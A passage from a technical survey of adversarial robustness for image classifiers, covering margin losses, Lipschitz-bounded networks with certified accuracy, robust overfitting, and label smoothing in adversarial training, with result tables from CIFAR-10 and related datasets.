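| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA training | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
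| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, DyART's robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher than that of adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. It is only 0.4 points higher than that of TRADES, with reported variations of 0.14 and 0.19, and TRADES does better at 12/255 and 16/255. DyART's clearest advantage over TRADES is its clean accuracy, which is 2.6 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 18.02%, compared with 16.46% for adversarial training and 17.79% for the best alternative.

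The ranking of DyART and TRADES depends on the budget, so results at a single budget can mislead. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies such changes in ranking by separating a network's logit margin before the attack from the amount it loses as the attack gets stronger. However, Ngnawé and colleagues found that logit margins are only weakly related to input margins in networks trained by MMA or DyART, so logit margins should be interpreted with care in those networks.

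### Margin losses in 2025 and 2026

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares the losses of Elsayed and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, treating both as cross-entropy plus a weighted term for the input margin. The comparison is useful because Elsayed and colleagues measure the slope at the clean image, while Xu and colleagues measure it at the boundary.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses margins to detect attacks. If a classifier's outputs change only slowly as its input changes, a small perturbation can't move an image far past the decision boundary, so a small margin may indicate an attack. According to the paper, methods that widen clean margins, including adversarial training, also strengthen its guarantee.

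*MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, includes an adversarial training procedure written by GPT-5.4. Its attack maximises cross-entropy plus a term that rewards a shrinking logit margin, and its training loss gives each example the weight

0.35 + 0.65 · max(1 − p_y, σ(−M))

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is meant to emphasise examples with small logit margins. But p_y can never exceed σ(M), as the limits on confidence for a given margin show, so 1 − p_y is always at least σ(−M). If both quantities come from the same image, the margin never affects the weight, which depends only on the probability of the correct class.

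## Margin losses in networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network can satisfy most margin losses by becoming steeper, which widens the logit gap without moving the decision boundary. Bounding the slope prevents this, so a larger logit margin guarantees a larger input margin. The guarantee covers every possible attack within the certified distance, but these networks are somewhat less accurate on clean inputs, and the certified distances are still short.

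### From a logit margin to a guaranteed distance

Suppose the logit vector z is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm. A perturbation δ then changes it by a vector Δ whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the correct class y and a rival j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j, and

|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ |Δ_y| + |Δ_j| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_y² + Δ_j²) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖

The second step holds because two numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal. Every gap starts at M or more, so no rival can catch up as long as

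‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The distance on the right is the input's certificate. Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that bounding the two logits separately would give 2 instead of √2. They also show that √2 is the best possible constant, since one logit can fall by exactly as much as the other rises.

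With L = 1, a logit margin of 0.5 certifies a distance of 0.35. The usual perturbation budget in this field, 36/255 (0.141), requires a margin of about 0.20. In a two-class network at temperature 1, that margin corresponds to a confidence of only 0.55.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a logit margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary was only about 0.07 away. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 0.34.

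A certificate can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. In the two-class example with logits f = 3x1 + 4x2 and 0, L is 5 and the margin at (1, 0.5) is 5, which certifies a distance of 0.71, while the true distance is 1. Changing the logits to f/2 and −f/2 keeps the same margin but lowers L to 3.54, which makes the certificate exact. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both M and L by 10, so the certificate doesn't change.

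Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Limiting the slope of each layer

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. In an ordinary network, this product is much larger than the true constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that it was about 40 times too large in a small convolutional network. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation DeepFool needed to change the prediction was 0.97.

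Most designs therefore keep every layer's constant at or below 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves the length of every vector. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so it doesn't strictly enforce the limit.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into a weight matrix that meets the limit.
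- The optimiser moves only among orthogonal matrices.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant only if the directions that successive layers stretch most line up. Orthogonal layers help because they stretch all directions equally, so they have no steepest direction that could be misaligned.

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale a layer's parameter matrix θ by dividing each column i by the square root of Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij. This works for any linear layer and with any loss. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) have sums of 2 and 3, so they become (0.71, 0) and (0.58, 0.58). The rescaled matrix multiplies the length of any vector by a factor between 0.41 and 1. If the columns had been perpendicular, the result would have been an orthogonal matrix.

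Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified as robust at distances comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

Limiting a classifier's slope doesn't in principle restrict its possible decision boundaries. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with L = 1 and the same boundaries. They trained a constrained network on CIFAR-100 with random labels, and it fitted 99.9% of them.

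### Training against an estimate of the slope

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, leaves the layers unconstrained and estimates the network's Lipschitz constant L during training. It adds √2·c·L to every wrong logit before computing the loss, where c is the desired certified distance. This offset grows in proportion to the logits, so scaling them up can't bring an example to the target distance, whereas it could overcome a fixed offset. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one example to each batch. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

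On the small convolutional network, the method raised the median certificate from 0.012 to 1.02, so the new network's median input margin is at least 1.02. DeepFool fooled the ordinary network at a median distance of 0.97, so that network's median input margin was at most 0.97. The median input margin must therefore have increased, and no failure of an attack could explain the result.

The evidence from a larger network is less conclusive. On SVHN, a 16-layer wide residual network had 55.11% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 20.98% for a network trained with weight decay. Clean accuracy fell from 98.31% to 96.38%. But the median certificate was only slightly above 0.029, so the only evidence for the gain at 0.5 is one attack with 100 iterations and no restarts.

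Two other methods in the same test limited the weight matrices without rewarding a margin, and they did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this partly to batch normalisation, which can rescale the features and cancel a limit on the weights.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, that limiting the slope may not enlarge the input margin. They train with a penalty that directly encourages larger input margins, using guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant along particular directions. They argue that tighter bounds avoid penalising the network more than necessary, and report competitive results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

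### How the loss divides the available slope

In an unconstrained network, the last layer can cancel out a training temperature by rescaling its weights. It can't do this when the Lipschitz constant L is fixed at 1, because the constraint limits how large the logits can grow. If two images from different classes are a distance D apart, their logit margins can then add up to at most √2·D. A wider margin for one image can therefore mean a narrower margin for the other, and the loss determines which image gets the wider one.

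Suppose a network outputs a single score with a slope of at most 1, and the sign of the score chooses between classes A and B. The certificate then equals the margin. One training example of class A is at distance 1 from a point shared by 20 examples of class B. If the A example has margin a, each B example can have a margin of at most 1 − a. The table gives the values that minimise the total cross-entropy.

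| Temperature | Margin of the A example | Margin of each B example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −2.07 | 3.07 |

At the low temperature, the network classifies all 21 examples correctly. A higher temperature weights the examples more equally, as it does in unconstrained networks, so the 20 B examples outweigh the single A example. The network then misclassifies the A example but certifies the B examples at almost five times the distance it did at the low temperature. An unconstrained network could classify all 21 correctly at either temperature by making its score steeper.

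Prach and Lampert's loss, which Brau and colleagues describe, has both a temperature t and an offset m:

loss = t · log(1 + Σ exp((z_j + m − z_y)/t)), summed over the wrong classes

As t approaches zero, this becomes a hinge loss with target m. As t grows, minimizing the loss approaches maximizing the average logit gap, regardless of which examples contribute to it. A typical choice for m is √2·L·ε, the margin needed to certify robustness within the budget ε.

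More recent losses adjust the offset for each example. EMMA (2023) bases the offset on the strongest rival class, so that the network doesn't use its limited slope on classes with much lower scores. Logit annealing (2025) reduces the reward for examples whose margins are already well above the target. Brau and colleagues call such losses "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget".

The random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues shows how much the loss can affect certified robustness. The same architecture fitted 99.9% of the training labels with cross-entropy and 99.8% with a loss that rewarded every increase in margin and added a hinge penalty for margins below 36/255. At a budget of 36/255, certified accuracy on the training images was 38% with cross-entropy and 91% with the other loss.

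### Temperature and the cost in accuracy

Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a number τ that they call the temperature, so their τ is 1/T in the convention used here. They trained a small convolutional network with L = 1 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, at six values of τ. The table lists the corresponding values of T, with certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD, both for perturbations measured in the L2 norm with pixel values from 0 to 1.

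| T | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | PGD, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | PGD, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 0.25 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 43.4% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

Raising the temperature T from 0.125 to 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by less than a point and adds 12 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Raising T further reduces clean accuracy steeply. The best temperature is 0.5 for a perturbation budget of 36/255 and 2 for 108/255. These values apply only to this pixel scale and Lipschitz constant. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the logit gaps could be 255 times as large, and the same temperatures would have a very different effect.

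The certified and PGD accuracies use the same norm and perturbation budget, so the true robust accuracy lies between them. At 108/255, this interval runs from 2.0% to 38.8% at the lowest temperature and from 29.7% to 35.1% at the highest. Part of the increase in certified accuracy therefore probably comes from tighter certificates rather than a more distant boundary. At both budgets, the best certified accuracy in the table is below the PGD accuracy of the network trained at T = 0.125, so the certificates don't prove that a higher temperature made any of these networks more robust. The PGD figures suggest a moderate gain in robustness up to T = 0.5, but PGD with 12 steps is a weak attack.

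### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt, a network with L = 1, has most of the highest certified accuracies in a January 2026 comparison. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson scaled it up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt* (2026). The network shifts features between neighbouring positions instead of using convolutions, and its optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. Its main predecessor is BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for the L2 norm. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

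| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prach and Lampert | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
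| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without generated images, Prach and Lampert's 2022 network still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower than the newer networks', and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 7 to 9 points lower. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by about 8 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255, far more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt did.

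On harder datasets, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 was 55.2% on CIFAR-100 with generated images (63.6% clean accuracy), 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet (45.5% clean) and 41.2% on ImageNet (57.0% clean). With 86 million parameters and generated images, BRONet reached a certified accuracy of 40.7% on ImageNet, only half a point below the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which was trained without generated images.

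Hu and colleagues also trained the largest LipNeXt for an L2 budget of 1 on ImageNet, by increasing the target distance in the loss. Certified accuracy at that budget was 22.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0%. The architecture was the same, so the 16-point drop came from training for wider margins.

None of these figures can be compared with accuracy under the usual L-infinity attacks at 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the budget of 36/255. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, an L2 certificate of 36/255 covers a change of 0.65/255 per value, which is less than one brightness level.

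A certificate can also be wrong because of how it is computed. Power iteration, a common way to estimate how much a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. They recommend methods that approach the value from above, and warn that low-precision arithmetic of the kind LipNeXt uses can also affect the bound. Attacking the certified inputs is a useful check because a single adversarial example within a certified distance proves that the certificate is wrong.

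## Changing the labels and the loss inside adversarial training

Adversarial training already moves the decision boundary away from the training images, so changing the labels or loss can only strengthen or weaken that effect. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises robust accuracy under strong attacks from about zero to about 50%, and softer labels add between a fraction of a percentage point and about two points. Softer labels seem to help mainly by keeping the network from memorising perturbed images. As in ordinary training, they can also make PGD overestimate robustness.

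### Robust overfitting

Longer training rarely harms an ordinary network's test accuracy, but it can make an adversarially trained network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first learning-rate cut and then declines, while the robust loss on training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table shows test accuracy under PGD in the L-infinity norm.

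| Dataset and budget | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The decline also occurred under the L2 norm, though it was only 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 128/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules and different network sizes did not prevent it. Weight penalties and data augmentation reduced it but did not clearly beat early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images gave better results than early stopping at some epochs, but it also made test performance erratic.

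Early stopping also accounts for much of the progress attributed to newer methods. Plain adversarial training reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10 when stopped early, about the same as the 56.6% published for TRADES, which also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues continued TRADES training to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

Someone testing a new loss should therefore stop both the baseline and the new network early, using held-out images to choose the epoch. If only the new network is stopped early, the comparison can show a gain of 8 points that the new loss didn't cause.

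### Why hard labels may contribute

An attack changes the training image, but adversarial training keeps the original hard label. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that this label no longer matches the true label distribution of the perturbed image, and that the mismatch acts like label noise. Suppose a perturbed photograph is labeled "cat", but only 70% of images like it show a cat and the other 30% show a dog. Raising the network's probability for "cat" from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the training loss on this photograph from 0.36 to 0.01, but raises the expected loss on new images like it from 0.61 to 1.39.

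*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) also attributes robust overfitting to memorising hard labels. In its experiments, robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where the original label is more likely to suit the perturbed image. The training images with the highest adversarial loss were also largely the same across networks, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the data.

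Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied these difficult images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. After the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise while robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change.

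Several further experiments suggest that a network can fit the hardest images under attack only by memorising them:

- Networks trained adversarially with the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them. Networks trained without them scored 0% on the same images.
- Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6% test accuracy, close to the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 8.7% robust accuracy, which is below chance, compared with 39.6% for the easiest.
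- Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, so their correct labels had contributed almost nothing to it.
- Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%.

Lee and colleagues also prove, for a linear classifier, that an attack widens the gap between the loss gradients of hard and easy examples. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y. If an attack lowers every logit margin by 1, this factor rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for an example with a margin of 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for one with a margin of 5. Adversarial training therefore concentrates on the hardest examples to fit even more than ordinary training does.

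### Uniform label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps training from pushing the network's predictions on perturbed images towards certainty. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with all other settings identical. For each network, they selected the epoch with the best PGD accuracy. The table gives accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

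| Smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, PGD | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

Moderate smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 0.8 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18, most of the gain disappeared as the smoothing strength rose from 0.3 to 0.4. On the wide network, AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 0.2 while PGD accuracy kept rising, so choosing the strength by PGD accuracy would lead to too much smoothing.

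The gain is small but probably real, since all eight smoothed networks in the table did better under AutoAttack than their hard-label counterparts. But it depends on the other settings. In a larger network with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, smoothing of 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 53.64% to 53.66%, and smoothing of 0.2 lowered it to 53.39%.

Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating the network's confidence. Calibration alone can't be the reason, because rescaling the logits also changes calibration but doesn't move the decision boundary. Smoothing must also change what the network learns, plausibly by reducing its memorisation of hard images.

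Ordinary training settings had much larger effects. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. On the ResNet-18, switching from gradient descent with momentum to Adam lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. Pang and colleagues surveyed published methods and found that they often used different weight decays. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from their training settings rather than their losses.

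### Smoothing with a single-step attack

Label smoothing can produce false robustness even in adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues used a procedure they call Mask-AT to train the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose accuracy under PGD rose from zero to about 75%. They added random noise to each image, took one gradient step to raise the loss, and moved the result back inside the budget of 8/255. They then smoothed the labels heavily, taking 0.75 of the probability from the correct class.

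They varied each part separately. Without smoothing, larger noise raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, and PGD attacks still succeeded. Adding smoothing to noise of up to six times the budget produced the high PGD scores. When they replaced the single step with ten, as in standard adversarial training, the false gain became much smaller.

The size of the noise helps explain this. If the noise on each pixel value is uniform between −6ε and 6ε and the gradient step has size ε, two thirds of the values end up at the edge of the perturbation budget, in the direction of the noise, regardless of the gradient. The training images are then closer to randomly perturbed images than to adversarial ones. This makes Mask-AT similar to label smoothing combined with Gaussian noise, which also had lower accuracy under stronger attacks than under PGD.

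Smoothing can strengthen the gradients that update the network, so the alternative explanation from Naseer and colleagues, that it always weakens them, is not true in general. At a confidence of 0.99, the gradient on the correct logit has size 0.01 with a hard label, but 0.74 with a target of 0.25. Their experiments still support the conclusion that evaluators should check how a method generates its training attacks before trusting PGD on a network with smoothed labels.

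### Soft labels from a teacher or from earlier epochs

Uniform smoothing treats all the wrong classes alike, although a perturbed car usually looks more like a truck than a frog. A second network, the teacher, can supply more specific labels. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, give the usual loss for this kind of distillation:

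(1 − λ) · cross-entropy(student, y) + λ · KL(student, teacher)

Both networks receive the perturbed image. Their logits are divided by a distillation temperature, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the resulting probabilities differ. At temperature 1, with the divergence taken from teacher to student, the training loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the label (1 − λ)y + λ times the teacher's probabilities. With λ = 0.5, a teacher that gives a car image 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck" produces targets of 0.8 and 0.15.

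Wei and colleagues argue that such labels preserve features that several classes share, like wheels. Wheels help distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the logit of "truck" on an image of a car. Under a hard label, any probability for "truck" adds to the loss. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. With a target of 0.15 for "truck", training doesn't penalise the shared feature until the probability exceeds that target.

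To test this, they measured how much each feature in the penultimate layer contributes to the logit of an image's own class. They averaged these contributions over the adversarial test images of each class and compared the averages between classes by cosine similarity. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes grew until epoch 108, when test robustness peaked, and had shrunk substantially by epoch 200. With a teacher, the overlap was about the same at the best epoch and at the end of training.

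The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Memorising individual images could also reduce the overlap, in which case the loss of shared features would be a result of robust overfitting rather than its cause. An experiment that preserved the shared features while keeping hard labels would distinguish between these two possibilities.

A network's own earlier predictions can replace the teacher. In temporal ensembling, as *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) describes it, training keeps a running average z of the predictions for each image and updates it after every epoch:

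z ← ηz + (1 − η)p

The loss then adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current prediction on the perturbed image and the normalised average. The penalty starts near the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting usually begins. If η is 0.9 and the average probability for an image's correct class is 0.40, a jump in the predicted probability to 0.95 moves the average only to 0.455, so the penalty discourages abrupt memorisation. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* proposes another version that corrects a model's probabilities before using them as labels, and reports that this reduces robust overfitting without manual tuning.

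Estimates of the gain from soft labels vary. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, distillation combined with averaging the weights over training raised it from 51.80% to 53.49%, and temporal ensembling raised it to 52.84%. The first baseline may have been lower because it had already overfitted, which would leave more lost accuracy to recover. Weight averaging also helps by itself, so not all of the gain to 53.49% comes from the soft labels.

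### Smoothing by difficulty or by class

If hard images cause the trouble, there is little reason to smooth the labels of easy ones. Lee and colleagues therefore set the target probability of the correct class to

1 − (1 − λ)s

where s is the image's difficulty, scaled from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target for the hardest. With λ = 0.6, an image of middling difficulty gets a target of 0.8. They measure difficulty on clean images for the first 90 epochs and apply the new labels from then on, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate.

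They compared this with uniform smoothing of the same average strength and with removing the hardest 10% of images. All the networks were wide 28-layer residual networks, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. A3 (adaptive auto attack) is a strong attack, separate from AutoAttack, that adapts its random starting points. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and attack | Hard labels | Hardest images removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
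|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.44% | 56.18% | 57.20% | 58.43% |
| CIFAR-10, A3 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100, A3 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| STL-10, A3 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
| SVHN, PGD | 52.88% | 55.52% | 66.20% | 76.53% |
| SVHN, A3 | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |

Under A3, smoothing by difficulty gave the best result on every dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it did 2 points better than uniform smoothing. The average amount of smoothing was the same, so the gain came from how it was distributed over the images. The CIFAR-10 gain was also about 2 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.5 points at 2/255.

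PGD can still be very misleading, as on SVHN, where smoothing by difficulty added almost 24 points under PGD but fewer than 7 under A3. Even the hard-label network was 18 points less robust under A3 than under PGD. The baseline was also weak, since TRADES with hard labels reached 47.46% under A3, more than any network in the SVHN row.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, do almost the opposite. They give the sharpest labels to the hardest classes, those easiest to attack, to raise accuracy on them. They first trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with smoothing of either 0.2 for every class, or 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Switching from uniform to class-specific smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD on the two hardest classes from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The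 average over all classes barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so the sampling error on these class differences is about 2 points, and both gains are well above it. PGD results are weak evidence for the claim, but smoothing is more likely to have inflated them for the easy classes, whose labels became softer. Zhao and colleagues build on this finding with a method that adjusts a teacher's temperature for each class, using lower temperatures for classes where the student makes more errors.

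Both approaches can work because they have different goals. Softer labels on hard images reduce memorisation, which can raise average robustness. Sharper labels on a hard class give that class more influence on the shared boundary, including for the images in it that the network can learn. Smoothing by difficulty could therefore leave a hard class worse off even as the average improves, so accuracy should be checked for each class.

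### A temperature on the clean images

Xuan and colleagues also tried their training temperature T in adversarial training. Their loss for an image x and its perturbed version x̃ is

cross-entropy(z(x)/T, y) + cross-entropy(z(x̃), y)

The temperature divides only the logits of the clean image. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50 under 20-step PGD.

| Temperature | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
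| 0.5 | 88.98% | 35.93% |
| 1 | 85.67% | 42.63% |
| 10 | 81.71% | 40.95% |
| 30 | 82.62% | 44.96% |
| 50 | 83.75% | 48.61% |
| 70 | 84.28% | 49.16% |
| 100 | 84.27% | 48.53% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 70 added 6.5 points, but the gain may have little to do with the softmax. The gradient of the clean term with respect to the correct logit is (p_y − 1)/T, so at T = 70 its magnitude is at most about 0.014. A high temperature therefore nearly removes the clean images from the loss and leaves ordinary adversarial training, which uses only perturbed images. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that way, with hard labels at temperature 1, and it had 53.58% accuracy under 10-step PGD.

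This doesn't fully explain the drop at T = 10, where both accuracies were lower than at T = 1. A control network trained at temperature 1 with the clean term multiplied by 1/70, or left out, would show whether temperature has any additional effect.

The results also need to be tested against stronger attacks, and AutoAttack would be suitable. The clean term still rewards very large raw margins, so some of the gradient problems that high temperatures may cause in ordinary training could remain. Until then, the results show only that accuracy under PGD increased.

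### Weighting images by their distance to the boundary

Another way to change the loss is to keep the labels but give some images more weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, starts from the idea that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image. It therefore gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, which are easier to attack, and less to those farther from it.

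GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by counting how many PGD steps it takes to change the prediction. The image's weight in the loss falls as the count rises, and the weights average 1. Training starts with equal weights because distance from the early boundary is a weak predictor of which images will be hard to protect.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), GAIRAT had a published accuracy of 53.76% under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.73% for plain adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network and repeated the attack with all the logits multiplied by 10. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%, and to 43.27% with 40 steps and five restarts. Multiplying the logits by 10 made the attack weaker against plain adversarial training, whose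 lowest accuracy, 46.08%, was measured with unscaled logits.

GAIRAT's 7-point advantage thus became a deficit of about 3 points. The deficit is a rough estimate because the two networks may have differed in weight decay and other settings, but the claimed gain disappeared. Taking 200 small PGD steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual check of adding more steps would have missed the problem.

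Hitaj and colleagues say the scaling restores suppressed gradients, but multiplying the logits pushes the softmax closer to saturation, so vanishing gradients can't be the main problem. A likelier cause is that GAIRAT's low weights leave many images with small logit gaps, so the attack averages the directions towards all the wrong classes. Suppose one wrong class trails the correct class by 0.5 and eight others trail it by 1. The closest wrong class gets 17% of the weight in the attack's gradient. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that to 95%, which lets the attack concentrate on one boundary. A targeted attack would have the same advantage without any scaling.

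GAIRAT's use of the step count may make the problem worse. If PGD fails on an image because of misleading gradients, GAIRAT treats the image as far from the boundary and lowers its weight, even if the boundary is close.

Weighting by other signs of difficulty has similar weaknesses. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, its accuracy was slightly higher than that of TRADES under PGD (59.05% against 58.46%) but almost 2 points lower under A3, at 52.19%. But DyART, which measures margins at the decision boundary, kept a small advantage over plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

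### Softer labels on top of stronger methods

The best-supported label changes are moderate uniform smoothing, tested with AutoAttack, and smoothing by difficulty, tested with A3. On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing adds at most 0.8 points to plain adversarial training and smoothing by difficulty adds about 2.2, compared with the roughly 50 points that adversarial training itself provides. These gains tend to be smaller when the baseline is already strong.

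Lee and colleagues added smoothing by difficulty to three other methods, again measuring CIFAR-10 accuracy under A3. The smoothing raised accuracy from 55.54% to 56.09% when added to adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. It raised accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81% when added to robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images, and from 52.19% to 53.18% when added to MART. The gain over TRADES alone was 1.1 points. Averaging the weights over training raised the accuracy of a network already trained with smoothing by difficulty from 53.98% to 55.91%, a larger gain than most of these label changes produced.

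## Estimating the robustness of a single prediction from its confidence

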